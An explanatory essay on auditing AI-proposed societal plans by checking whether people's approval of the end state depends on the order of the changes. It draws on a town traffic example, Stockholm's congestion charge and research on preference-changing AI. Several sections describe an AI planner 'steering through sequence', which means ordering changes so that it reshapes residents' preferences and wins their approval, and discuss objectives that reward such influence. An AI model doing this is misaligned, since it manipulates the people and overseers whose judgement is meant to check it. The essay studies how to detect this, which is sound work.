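# Testing a planned transformation by comparing different orders of the same changes

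## What the audit checks and why the order of changes matters

An order audit checks a plan to transform a town, an institution or a whole society in several steps. It tests whether people would still approve of the end result if the same steps had come in a different order. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because an AI system that plans such a transformation would usually choose both the steps and their order. Economists and political scientists have studied the order of reforms for decades, but mostly to learn how to get the reforms adopted.

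Suppose a town council wants a quieter centre and asks an AI system for a plan. The system proposes running frequent buses to every neighbourhood, closing the market square to cars, and charging drivers who enter the centre on weekdays. The plan's endpoint is the state of the world once all three changes are in place, excluding what anyone thinks of it.

Suppose the buses come first. Residents get used to leaving the car at home. A year later the square closes, few people miss the parking, and the Saturday market spreads into the space. By the time the charge starts, most residents rarely drive into the centre and regard those who do as a nuisance. When the council asks residents about the finished town, 60 in 100 approve.

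Now suppose the charge comes first. There are no decent buses yet, so people pay the charge, complain and organise against it. Closing the square then looks like a second attack on drivers. By the time the buses arrive, many residents see them as the council's excuse for everything else. This time 40 in 100 approve of the finished town. The timetable, square and charge are the same as in the previous case, but residents have come to judge them differently.

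The numbers are invented, but real public opinion has shifted this much. Stockholm started a congestion charge as a trial in January 2006. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys and found 34% support just before the trial, 53% four months into it and 68% in 2011. The city held its referendum after the trial, and 53% of valid votes favoured keeping the charge. Eliasson considers that timing crucial. Edinburgh voted before its charge could begin, and a clear majority rejected it, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, a news item from T&E, a European transport campaign group. The cities differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

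Eliasson doubts that support for the charge rose mainly because Stockholmers learned that it worked. Belief in its benefits rose only a little in 2006 and had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, yet support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Some evidence does fit the learning explanation. The University of Aberdeen's *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period* describes a study in which 48% of respondents said they had overestimated the costs beforehand.

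He also has reason to distrust what people remember. The share of respondents who intended to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points between 2005 and 2006, but in 2007 only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. Many who changed their minds had apparently forgotten doing so. Asking residents at the end whether a plan has changed them is therefore a poor substitute for comparing orders.

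### Planner, evaluator and executor

The audit assumes three separate roles. A planner, here usually a highly capable AI system, proposes the changes and their order. Evaluators, who may be people or separate AI systems, judge the plan before executors carry it out.

Eric Drexler argued for this kind of division under the name "open agency". In an open agency, generative models produce many different plans on request, and diverse, independent critics help people choose among them. Other agents then take incremental actions within schedules and budgets, while separate monitors watch the results and guide revisions. These are roles, so very capable models could fill any or all of them. Drexler contrasted this arrangement with the older picture of a single powerful agent that has its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans.

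The arrangement suits an order audit because the plan is written in a document that others can read. Evaluators can put the town's three changes in different orders and ask what would happen in each case. With a single opaque agent, they might learn the order only as the changes happened.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad, describes a more detailed version. Some systems would model the world and find out what people want, others would plan using that model, and others would act. Before deployment, stakeholders would receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world was heading without it, and then decide collectively. Davidad marked the draft as largely outdated in March 2024, in favour of a later programme called Safeguarded AI. The review step is still a useful example because it is careful but would miss the problem in the town. Stakeholders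 would compare the plan with the status quo, but nobody would be assigned to compare it with the same changes made in a different order.

Separating the planner from the evaluator stops the planner from judging its own work, but the plan can still change the people whose approval it needs. Even a wholly independent evaluator can correctly forecast that residents will like the finished town, and then mistakenly treat that forecast as proof that the plan is good.

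Even explaining a plan to people may change them a little. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with a language model temporarily shifted people's stated value priorities toward personal concerns. The comparison group read fixed considerations that the researchers had drawn from the same models, and could not reply. A temporary shift after a short exchange is weak evidence about a plan that takes years, but it does mean that an AI system can influence residents while consulting them.

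Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot separate a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their agreement by changing what they want. Like earlier work on dynamic reward models, they treat preferences as changing along with the world as the AI acts. One safeguard they propose is reflective endorsement, which rules out a trajectory if people looking back on all of it, with the preferences they hold at its end, would be too dissatisfied with it.

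On its own, that rule would pass the buses-first plan, because residents would look back on it with preferences that the planner's choice of order helped produce. Kanwal and Tran pair the rule with a cap on how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences from a baseline. The cap would catch large shifts, but a small one can change what the majority prefers, so two orders could both stay under the cap and still end in opposite verdicts.

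### Steering through sequence

Steering through sequence means choosing an order because it leads people to approve an endpoint they would otherwise have rejected. The town's planner steers through sequence if it puts the buses first because it predicts 60% approval with that order and 40% with the other. It can do this without lying about anything, and with every change on a published list that every resident can read.

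A vote at the end doesn't reveal this because it records what residents think after one order of changes. Residents who have been through the buses-first plan have no experience of the alternative to compare it with.

Voting on each step gives residents a chance to stop, but nobody votes on the order. Residents vote on the charge only after the buses and the square have changed how they live, and they decide only whether to take one more step from there. Step-by-step voting also keeps the town from getting the evidence that would expose the steering. If the planner had begun with the charge, residents would probably have voted it down at once, and the town would never have learned what they would think at the end of that order. Adding a final vote doesn't help much, because all the votes still come from a single order.

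Step-by-step approval has another weakness, even when nobody's values change. Dewatripont and Roland (1992) modelled a government that must win a majority for its reforms. They showed that, even when voters are not confused, the government can get a majority to vote for a scheme that harms majority interests over time. It does this by using the threat of its future proposals. A group that expects to be in the minority tomorrow accepts concessions today, and the government uses that group's votes to extract gains from another group.

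Choosing an order of changes to win support is an established technique. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, concluded that a good sequence of reforms should create constituencies for further reforms. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, define policy sequencing as a strategic ordering that may make more ambitious policies feasible later. A typical sequence offers subsidies for clean technology first and raises carbon prices afterwards. An AI planner would not have to invent this technique, and someone who uses it may have good motives. The audit is meant to show when approval depends on the order of the changes.

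### Order dependence and path dependence

A plan shows order dependence when the verdict on its endpoint differs between at least two admissible orders, meaning orders that respect what must physically or legally come first. Three changes have at most six orders. Write *E* for the endpoint and *v*(*s*) for people's value state after order *s*: everything about them that affects how they judge outcomes, including their preferences, beliefs and habits. If *J* is the verdict, approve or reject, the plan is order-dependent when

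*J*(*E*, *v*(*s*)) ≠ *J*(*E*, *v*(*t*))

for some pair of admissible orders *s* and *t*. If *J* comes out the same for every admissible order, the plan is order-invariant. *E* is identical on both sides, and this narrows down what can explain a difference. Montfort and colleagues suggest, for example, that charging stations for electric cars can make a later carbon price easier to accept by giving drivers an alternative. In an order audit the stations are there at the end either way. Their presence can't explain why the verdicts differ, though the habits and beliefs that people formed by having them early might.

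Path dependence is broader than order dependence. It means that values depend on some feature of the route, which could be the order of the changes, their pace, how officials introduce them, or accidents along the way, such as a bus strike in the first month. A plan can therefore be path-dependent even if the order of its changes makes no difference.

An online experiment on carbon taxes shows that pace alone can matter. In *Gradual Policy Reforms*, Koch and Nafziger (2024) gave some voters a one-step choice about a high CO2 tax. Others first decided on an intermediate tax and then chose between keeping it and moving to the high one. Fewer voters backed the high tax when it came in two steps, although the researchers had expected that gradual reform might raise support by shifting norms and correcting misperceptions. People seemed content with the intermediate tax and reacted badly to being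 asked for more. The experiment involved a single tax that only went up, so there was no order to rearrange. An audit that shuffled a plan's changes while keeping its pace fixed could not detect an effect like this.

Order dependence alone does not prove intent, so to establish steering, an evaluator needs evidence about why the planner chose the order it did. Suppose three of the town's six orders end in approval. A planner that ignored public opinion and picked an order at random would get approval half the time. A planner might also have a sensible reason for putting the buses first, such as giving drivers another way into the centre before the charge begins.

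Steering can happen without a deliberate scheme. If developers reward planners for plans that people approve of afterwards, and people approve more after some orders than after others, training will favour planners that pick those orders. Kanwal and Tran also allow that a system may change what people want as a byproduct of optimisation.

### The audit in outline

An order audit takes one endpoint, finds out or predicts how people would judge it after each of several admissible orders of the same changes, and checks whether the verdicts agree. That involves six tasks:

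1. List the changes, such as the buses, the square and the charge, and describe the endpoint they lead to.
2. Choose which admissible orders to compare.
3. Fix the endorsement rule, which states whose judgement of the endpoint counts, at what time, and compared with what.
4. Predict or measure the verdict after each order.
5. Compare the verdicts.
6. Decide whether to go ahead, change the plan or drop it.

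Evaluators should do the first three before they see any verdicts. Otherwise someone can pick the orders or the rule that gives the answer they want.

### How far the idea has got

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an order audit of a real plan, though the parts exist separately. The formal parts include models like those of Dewatripont and Roland, and the philosopher Christian List's results on when the order of a group's decisions changes the outcome.

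Software researchers already run a similar check on AI agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) includes a test that shuffles the documents an agent has retrieved and checks that the facts in its answer stay the same. *ReplayLens* (2026) comes closer to an order audit, because it rearranges an agent's recorded history and then gives the agent the same task. It describes the comparison as "same agent, same future question, different history arrangement". An order audit needs nearly the same design, but researchers can't reset a town and replay its past as they can with an agent.

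*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that two language models can reach the same agreement score by different training paths and then differ in how easily their preferences flip. When the researchers tried to flip preferences without retraining, a model's resistance depended largely on the preference it had acquired in the first stage. Nobody has shown that people are like this, but if they are at all similar, two orders of the same changes could produce the same approval rate while leaving one population much readier to change its mind.

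Research on people has come close to comparing different orders of the same changes, but has not done so. Eliasson followed one city through one sequence of events. Koch and Nafziger varied the number of steps. Montfort and colleagues asked Swiss voters to judge carbon-pricing proposals of varying design just before a national vote on climate law in June 2021. Voters who thought earlier climate policies had worked were more supportive of higher carbon prices. That fits the idea that benefits should come before costs, but the researchers did not randomise the order of the policies. The respondents had lived through only the sequence Switzerland followed, so the survey could not measure what they would have thought after a different one.

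## Listing the changes and choosing which orders to compare

Before evaluators can compare orders, they have to decide what counts as one change. The town's plan seemed to contain three: the buses, the square and the charge. But suppose the council has to open a delivery lane behind the shops before it can close the square, and put up cameras before it can charge drivers. Suppose also that "frequent buses" means both more buses and lower fares, and the council could do either without the other. The plan then has six changes and 180 possible orders instead of six.

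### Splitting the plan

Two parts of the plan can be treated as separate changes if the council could delay one by a year while going ahead with the other, and residents would notice. More buses and lower fares are separate changes by this test, but two camera posts on the same street are not, because nobody's view of the town will depend on which post went up first.

A list of changes drawn up from the endpoint would leave out temporary measures. Suppose the planner wants to start with a month of free bus travel. The finished town would show no trace of it, but it might shape what residents think. Evaluators can list it as two changes, starting the free travel and ending it. A charge that begins at £2 and later rises to £5 also counts as two changes.

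Each extra change multiplies the number of possible orders, so planners may be tempted to list a few large changes instead of many small ones. But a planner could bundle steps into a single change to hide the effect of their order.

Evaluators then record which changes must come before which, and why. In the town, the cameras must precede the charge, and the delivery lane must precede the closing of the square. Only physical and legal reasons count. The claim that "drivers will be furious if the charge comes before the buses" is a prediction about how people will react, which is what the audit is meant to test. If a planner could enter it as a constraint, it would rule out the awkward orders before anyone examined them. Constraints are probably the easiest part of an audit to rig, so evaluators should check every one themselves.

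Constraints can also contradict each other. If the bus company won't add buses until the charge brings in money, and the law forbids the charge until the extra buses run, the plan has no admissible order.

### Counting the orders

Mathematicians call a consistent set of such constraints a partial order. Each admissible order of the plan, meaning a full sequence that respects the constraints, is a linear extension of that partial order. Without constraints, *n* changes have *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so six changes have 720 and ten have 3,628,800.

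The town's six changes can be arranged in 720 orders. The cameras come before the charge in half of these, and the lane comes before the square in half of those, which leaves 720/4 = 180 orders.

Dividing by two for each constraint works here because the two constraints have no change in common. *Modeling and designs for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with four items, which have 24 orders without constraints. Two constraints that share no item leave six orders. If one item must precede two others, eight remain, because that item comes first among the three in a third of all orders.

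When the constraints are more complicated, evaluators can count the possible orders by working through every set of changes the council could have completed at some point. The empty set can be reached in one way. For each larger set, evaluators identify the changes that could have come last, count the ways to reach the set without each one, and add those counts together. The six-change town has only 36 such sets, and ten unconstrained changes have 1,024.

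The number of sets can double with each added change, so this gets slow for large plans. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (Oka, 2026) presents an exact method, developed with help from Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT, whose running time grows by a factor of about 1.79 per change at worst. That is still exponential, but either method can easily handle a plan with a dozen changes. Finding out what people would think after each order is much harder than counting the orders.

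### Swapping neighbouring changes

A shortcut can avoid most of that work. If *s* and *t* are two different admissible orders, then *s* must contain two neighbouring changes that *t* puts in the opposite order. Neither change can depend on the other, since both orders are admissible, so swapping them in *s* gives another admissible order that is slightly closer to *t*. Repeating this turns *s* into *t*. The shortest route takes one swap for each pair of changes that *s* and *t* put in opposite order. *Weak Dominance Drawings and Linear Extension Diameter* (2011) uses this count to measure the distance between orders. With ten unconstrained changes, the shortest route takes at most 45 swaps.

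Suppose that no such swap affects people's resulting value state. Residents who see the square close and then start paying the charge would end up with the same preferences, beliefs and habits as residents who pay first and lose the square afterwards. The remaining changes would then act on the same people in the same town, so the final value state would be the same too. Since swaps can turn any admissible order into any other, all the orders must end in the same value state and the same verdict. This holds only if the value state includes everything that will shape people's reactions to later changes, such as a grudge nobody has yet had a reason to voice.

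Ten unconstrained changes contain 45 pairs. For each pair, any of the other eight changes may or may not have happened already, which gives 2⁸ = 256 contexts. That makes 45 × 256 = 11,520 comparisons, against more than 3.6 million orders. The saving is large only for longer plans:

| Unconstrained changes | Admissible orders | Swap comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 720 | 240 |
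| 8 | 40,320 | 1,792 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 11,520 |

Constraints also reduce the number of comparisons, because some changes can never be next to each other and some contexts can never arise. The six-change town needs 73 comparisons.

Whether two changes can be swapped can depend on the order of the earlier changes, not just on which ones have happened. *Reductions for Safety Proofs (Extended Version)* (2019) allows for this in computer programs, where two steps may be swappable after one history and not after another. If evaluators had to treat every history of the other eight changes separately, they would have to compare each pair after 109,601 histories. The whole check would take nearly five million comparisons, more than the number of possible orders of all ten changes.

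Evaluators can avoid this by working forward from the start. If swapping the first two changes never matters, people's value state after two changes depends only on which two were made. Evaluators can then safely ignore history when checking swaps in second and third place, and so on for later positions. Once a check fails, they have to follow the two histories separately from that point.

Each pair needs to be tested in more than one context, because the changes already made can affect whether the order matters. Suppose evaluators compare "square, then charge" with "charge, then square" in a town that already has its new buses, and find no difference. Without the buses, paying the charge first might turn people against closing the square, while people who lost the square first might accept it calmly. Testing each pair in a single context would take only 45 comparisons for a ten-change plan,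 but it would miss order effects that appear only in the other 255 combinations of the remaining eight changes.

Another difficulty is that the argument works only if the value state is exactly the same after a swap, which no survey can establish. If evaluators ignore shifts in approval of up to one percentage point, 45 such shifts could in principle add up to a 45-point difference between two distant orders. The tolerance for a single swap therefore has to be much smaller than the gap that would change the verdict.

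The condition is also stricter than an audit needs, because it is sufficient for equal verdicts but not necessary. People might care more about clean air after one order than after another and approve of the finished town either way. Or drivers might resent paying before the buses arrive and forget about it a year later. A failed swap check doesn't by itself show order dependence, but evaluators can use it to choose which orders to follow through to the end.

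### The same problem in software

Software testers have faced a similar problem for decades. A concurrent program runs several threads, or streams of instructions, at once. The computer can interleave their steps in an enormous number of ways, and sometimes only a few of those trigger a bug. Partial-order reduction groups the interleavings that differ only in the order of independent steps and runs at least one from each group.

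*Unfolding-based Partial Order Reduction* (Rodríguez, Sousa and colleagues, 2015) defines when swapping two steps is harmless. Two steps commute at a given state of the program if neither makes the other possible or impossible and both orders lead to the same state. The paper's form of independence requires the steps to commute at every state the program can reach, which is the same as requiring a check of every context.

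In towns too, one step can make a later one impossible. If the charge comes first and voters remove the council, the square may never close. That order is admissible because nothing physical or legal rules it out, but it doesn't reach the endpoint, so there is no verdict on the finished town to compare. Evaluators should report such orders as unfinished, because omitting them would remove the orders that people disliked most.

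In software, too, a method can treat two orders as different when swapping the steps doesn't change the result. *Quantifying the Advantage of Coarser DPOR* (Zhang, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which *n* threads each write to the same location and no thread reads it. The classical method treats all *n*! orders as different because the writes conflict. A coarser method looks only at which write each read picks up, so it puts all *n*! orders into one group. In another of the paper's programs, each thread adds an item to the front of a shared list. Every step then reads what the previous one left behind, so both methods find *n*! groups.

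Grouping orders by verdict is similarly coarser than grouping them by value state. It can merge many more orders but takes more work. Evaluators can see a changed value state right after a swap, but they have to follow an order to its end to get a verdict. Zhang and colleagues find a similar trade-off in software. On one benchmark, a checker using the coarser grouping was 16.4 times as fast as the checker it was compared with. On another, where the coarser grouping saved no runs, it took 1.64 times as long.

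The analogy with software testing is limited, because testers can read a program's memory exactly and restart it as often as they like. With people, evaluators can usually check only roughly whether swapping two changes makes no difference to the result, so they have less reason to skip orders that seem redundant.

### Drawing orders at random

When evaluators can't check every order or every swap, they can draw a random sample. For the town, they could list all 180 valid orders and pick from the list at random, or they could shuffle the six changes and discard any result that breaks a constraint, which would keep one shuffle in four on average.

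Building each order step by step, choosing at random from whatever could come next, gives some orders too much weight. Suppose that, of the original three changes, the buses must precede the charge. Three orders are then admissible, and the square comes first in only one of them. Step-by-step choice would produce that order half the time, because only the buses and the square are available at the start.

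For long plans with many constraints, the standard approach is to start with any admissible order and repeatedly make random permitted swaps. *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits* (Huber, 2025) gives a version, with code, that makes every admissible order exactly equally likely. *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions* (Wang, 2026) proves that a related shuffle, which moves a change past several neighbours at a time, makes the orders nearly equally likely after on the order of *n* log *n* moves for *n* changes, whatever the constraints.

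Suppose evaluators draw 60 times from the town's 180 orders and always get the same verdict as for the planner's own order. An order fails if it gets a different verdict. If a share *p* of the orders fail, the chance of seeing no failure in 60 draws is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the orders fail. Order-invariance requires that no order fail, but up to about nine still could, or up to seven if the evaluators made sure that all 60 draws were different.

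A small random sample of orders can expose a planner who steers the outcome by choosing a rare favourable order. If half of the possible orders end in rejection, ten random draws will miss all of them only about once in a thousand tries. Even a larger sample can't prove that every order agrees.

Evaluators can also choose a sample that covers certain patterns. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) describes *sequence covering arrays*, which are sets of orders in which every valid sequence of any *t* events appears at least once, possibly with other events in between. For pairs, two orders can be enough. The town could compare "more buses, lower fares, lane, square, cameras, charge" with "cameras, charge, lane, square, lower fares, more buses", which reverses every pair that the constraints leave free.

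There aren't always two orders that disagree about every free pair, meaning every pair of items that can go in either order. In *Linear Extension Diameter of Downset Lattices of 2-Dimensional Posets*, Felsner and Massow (2009) give an example with six items and seven free pairs, in which no two orders disagree about more than six of the pairs.

Statisticians choose samples of orders for a similar purpose in order-of-addition experiments, where the researcher adds the same components in different orders and measures the result. *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2018) mentions a chemical reaction whose performance depended strongly on the order in which chemists added the reagents. For ten items, four of which must come before the other six, Chen and colleagues cut 17,280 possible orders to 288 without losing efficiency under their statistical model.

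That model gives each pair of items a single order effect and adds the effects up. For the town, it assumes that putting the charge before the square matters equally with and without the buses. A design like this could help evaluators find which pairs matter most, but it can't establish that all orders agree, because it assumes there are no effects of context, and those effects are why testing each pair only once is unsafe.

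### Searching for the worst order

Evaluators can deliberately search for any order that people would reject. They start from the planner's order, predict approval after each permitted swap of two adjacent changes, keep the swap that lowers predicted approval most, and repeat. This search can get stuck at an order where no single swap would lower predicted approval further, even though a bigger rearrangement would. It helps to start again from several random orders, or from an informed guess, such as putting all the burdens first and all the benefits last.

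A clever search may not beat a random one. According to *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025), randomised methods for choosing the order of a program's steps tend to outperform systematic ones at scale. *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* (2025) uses random search as a baseline to check whether more sophisticated methods are worth the trouble. It runs each test case 30 times to estimate how often the case triggers a bug. Evaluators who search with a noisy model or small groups of people also need to repeat their tests, because the lowest approval figure among many is likely to be low partly by luck. They should test the apparent worst order again with fresh data before relying on it.

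AI agents may make targeted search more effective. *REINS* (2026) uses an agent to trigger concurrency bugs by guiding the scheduling of a program's threads. An AI evaluator could similarly read a plan, work out which early change would cause the most resentment, and propose an order that maximizes the effect of that resentment.

A single confirmed failure disproves order-invariance, but it doesn't show how common failures are. If a search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search is at finding them. It makes sense to sample orders at random first, then search from the worst orders in the sample, and report the two results separately. Otherwise a reader might mistake nine failures found by a determined search for nine failures in a random sample.

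### What to hold equal

A comparison of orders is only informative if little else differs. Evaluators should hold five things equal:

- The endpoint. Fares, bus frequency and the level of the charge must all be the same at the end. If an early charge drives shops out of business, residents may be judging empty shops, and the two finished towns are no longer the same town.
- Total time. The period from the first change to the last should be equally long.
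- Pace. The gaps between changes should match, since pace alone affected support in Koch and Nafziger's experiment.
- Information. Residents should get the same facts about each change and the same amount of warning about what comes next. The questionnaire should be identical too, including the order of its questions. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated their health lower when that question came before one about chronic conditions.
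- The delay before asking. Evaluators should wait equally long after the last change before they ask for a verdict.

A careless evaluator might survey one group a month after its last change and the other a year after. But even when all five things are equal, an effect of timing can be mistaken for an effect of order.

Suppose the changes come at months 0, 12 and 24, and everyone answers the survey at month 30. Suppose also that approval depends only on how long residents have lived with the charge, with 40% approving during its first year and 60% once they have had it for two years. If the order is buses, square, charge, residents have paid for 6 months by the survey, and 40% approve. If it is charge, square, buses, they have paid for 30 months, and 60% approve. The evaluators report a 20-point gap between the orders, but it exists only because one group has had longer to get used to paying.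 Approval in this example doesn't depend on whether the buses made the charge easier to accept or the charge made people like the square less.

The same mistake can hide a real effect. If having the buses first adds a lasting 20 points, both groups will be at 60% in month 30, and the order will seem to make no difference.

No timetable removes this problem entirely, because moving a change earlier always gives people longer to live with it. But evaluators can ask again later. By month 54 both groups have had the charge for more than two years. If the earlier gap arose only because one group had had longer to get used to the charge, both will be at 60%. If introducing the buses first helped, the figures will be 80% and 60%. Evaluators can also run one order at two speeds. Any gap between those two runs must come from timing, since the order is the same in both. The size of that gap gives a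 rough idea of how much timing could contribute to the gap between different orders.

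## Deciding what counts as endorsing the endpoint

Holding these five things equal lets evaluators ask residents the same question after every order. But evaluators can't use the question "Would people still endorse the finished town?" until they specify which people, at what moment, and compared with what.

The result depends on who is surveyed. If 40 of 100 residents approve of the finished town and 25 of the other 60 move away before the survey, approval rises from 40% to 53% (40 of 75), although nobody has changed their mind. The timing of the survey matters as much. Support for Stockholm's charge was twice as high in 2011 as just before the trial, and a pollster could defend asking at either time. The comparison matters too, because residents might prefer the finished town to the old one but like a version without the charge better than either.

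An endorsement rule settles all three points. Research on AI systems that change what their users want offers a ready-made list of candidates.

### A model in which values can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. In that model a system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores every step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, lets the reward function change too. It has five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩:

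- *S* is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible states of the person, each written θ. These correspond to the value states of an order audit.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a*, taken when the world is in *s* and the person in θ, leads to world *s*′ and value state θ′.
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that a person in θ gives to the step from *s* to *s*′ by action *a*.

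A person in one value state can score steps that happen while they are in another. For instance, while sober, you can have firm views about what a friend should do if you get drunk. This is why the model needs a family of reward functions and leaves open which of them should count.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total score that θ would give. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every value state that some policy could bring about.

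Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives 10 points to each step in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step in which it shows him conspiracies. Influenced Bob gives −100 and 100. Over three steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

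| Policy | Scored by natural Bob | Scored by influenced Bob | Scored by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave him alone | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show him conspiracies | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system to leave him alone, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, whereas influenced Bob wants the conspiracies, even if he were to stop being a conspiracy theorist. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

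Most readers will side with natural Bob. But the same paper gives a second example with identical numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge, but once energised she does, and she wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired. Here many people would side with energised Diana, the self the trainer has influenced. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which self should judge. Likewise, evaluators running an audit can't derive the endorsement rule from survey data, however good the data are.

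### Eight objectives as endorsement rules

The paper compares eight objectives that a system could pursue when values change. These objectives score the whole process, but an audit judges only the endpoint, so each objective needs some adaptation.

| Objective | As an endorsement rule for the town | Can the verdict vary with the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ask about the planned town after every change and add up the answers | Yes |
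| Final reward | Ask after the last change | Yes |
| Initial reward | Ask before the first change | No |
| Natural shifts reward | Ask what residents would have thought by then without the plan | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ask after every change, but allow only orders that leave residents' values as they would have been without the plan | No, though it can forbid some orders |
| Myopic reward | Before each change, ask whether residents want that change, ignoring later ones | Yes |
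| Privileged reward | Ask what people would say in one chosen value state, such as being fully informed | No |
| Unanimous improvement over inaction (ParetoUD) | Pass the endpoint only if people in every value state that could arise like it at least as much as leaving the town alone | No, it gives one verdict for the whole plan |

Final judgement is the natural choice for a survey, and it is a sensible one because people often refine their views with experience. But it ignores everyone's earlier objections, so it rewards a system for producing a satisfied judge. With Bob, it favours conspiracies even over a single step, because influenced Bob scores that step at 100, while natural Bob would have scored being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them, and they connect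 it with flattery and deception.

Real-time judgement does count Bob's first objection, at −100, but two later approvals outweigh it. The paper proves a more general result for a simple model with two value states and a one-way change between them. If the average score per step after influence can exceed the best average without it, real-time reward favours influence once the time horizon is long enough. Evaluators who polled the town after every change and kept polling for years would have the same problem, since the late approvals would eventually outweigh the early objections.

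Initial judgement keeps a system from creating the values it is judged by, but it can lock in the initial values. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would turn him back if he recovered. In Stockholm, this rule would have treated the low support before the trial as final. The rule also doesn't reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though each step scores −10 points by his new values.

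The natural shifts rule lets values develop as they would have without the system. It excludes any improvement the plan itself might bring, such as drivers discovering that they like the bus, and it would still push the poet into poetry. Applying it also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. For example, a council that drops this plan will probably do something else about its traffic.

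The constrained rule is stricter and allows no departure from the natural course of people's values. In most of the paper's examples, only inaction satisfies it. A town could rarely satisfy it, because value states include habits, and even a bus service changes the habits of the people who start using it.

The myopic rule judges each step only by the preferences people have at that moment. This protects Bob while he has his natural preferences, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories. A recommender system that looks one step ahead keeps serving clickbait, which raises today's score but erodes the user's trust. In the town, a myopic rule would tend to reject any order that begins with a change that makes residents worse off at first, however much they might later value what follows.

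Privileged judgement works well if the chosen value state is the right one. But someone has to choose it, and philosophers disagree about which of a person's selves has that authority. Another problem, shown by the poet example, is that serving one value state faithfully can still move the person out of it.

Unanimous improvement avoids the choice by requiring a policy to do at least as well as inaction under every value state. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for some value state without making it worse for another. This protects every version of the person, but a single hostile version can veto a policy. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracies and tired Diana vetoes the nudges, so in both cases the system may only do nothing. In a town, residents would hold the veto as they are after whichever order of changes makes them angriest. Evaluators would also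 have to say whether "everyone" means every resident or only a majority in every value state, which is a much weaker requirement.

The table's last column matters most for an order audit. Asking residents before the first change fixes the value state at *v*₀, and *J*(*E*, *v*₀) is the same whatever order follows, so every plan would appear order-invariant, even one whose planner uses the order of changes to steer residents. The natural shifts and privileged rules have the same limitation. Evaluators can use them to assess whether the endpoint is good, but they can detect an effect of order only with a rule that lets the order affect the judge. The simplest such rule is final judgement. It is a poor rule when applied to a single order, for the reasons Bob illustrates, but becomes more useful when evaluators apply it to several orders and compare the results.

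### Counting only choices that hold in every frame

Economists faced a similar problem when experiments showed that people choose differently depending on how and when they are asked. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed counting a choice only if the person makes it however and whenever they are asked.

They describe a choice as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is an *ancillary condition*, or frame: something that may affect the choice but that a planner should not count when judging the outcome. The timing of the choice can be a frame, as can the default option or an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. Write *C*(*X*, *d*) for what the person would choose. Option *x* is then *unambiguously chosen* over *y*, written *x* *P*\* *y*, when

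*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every relevant (*X*, *d*) in which both *x* and *y* are available.

This relation ranks *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the relation has no cycles, so it can't rank *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. They also prove that if someone picks an option in any relevant frame, the relation doesn't rank another available option above it. No other relation that meets this second condition ranks more pairs.

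To use Bernheim and Rangel's rule in an audit, evaluators treat each order as a frame. The finished town is unambiguously better than the old one if people never choose the old one, whatever the order. If they choose differently after different orders, the two towns are unranked. Unanimous improvement is a similar test, but under it such disagreement means that the council should leave the town alone, whereas Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives the old town no special protection.

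It is debatable whether an order counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who picks one option in advance and another when the moment comes. An economist could remove the conflict by including the time of choice in the description of each option, but then no choice would offer any guidance about the others. Likewise, if evaluators treated "the finished town, reached by buses first" and "the finished town, reached by charge first" as different endpoints, they would have nothing to compare.

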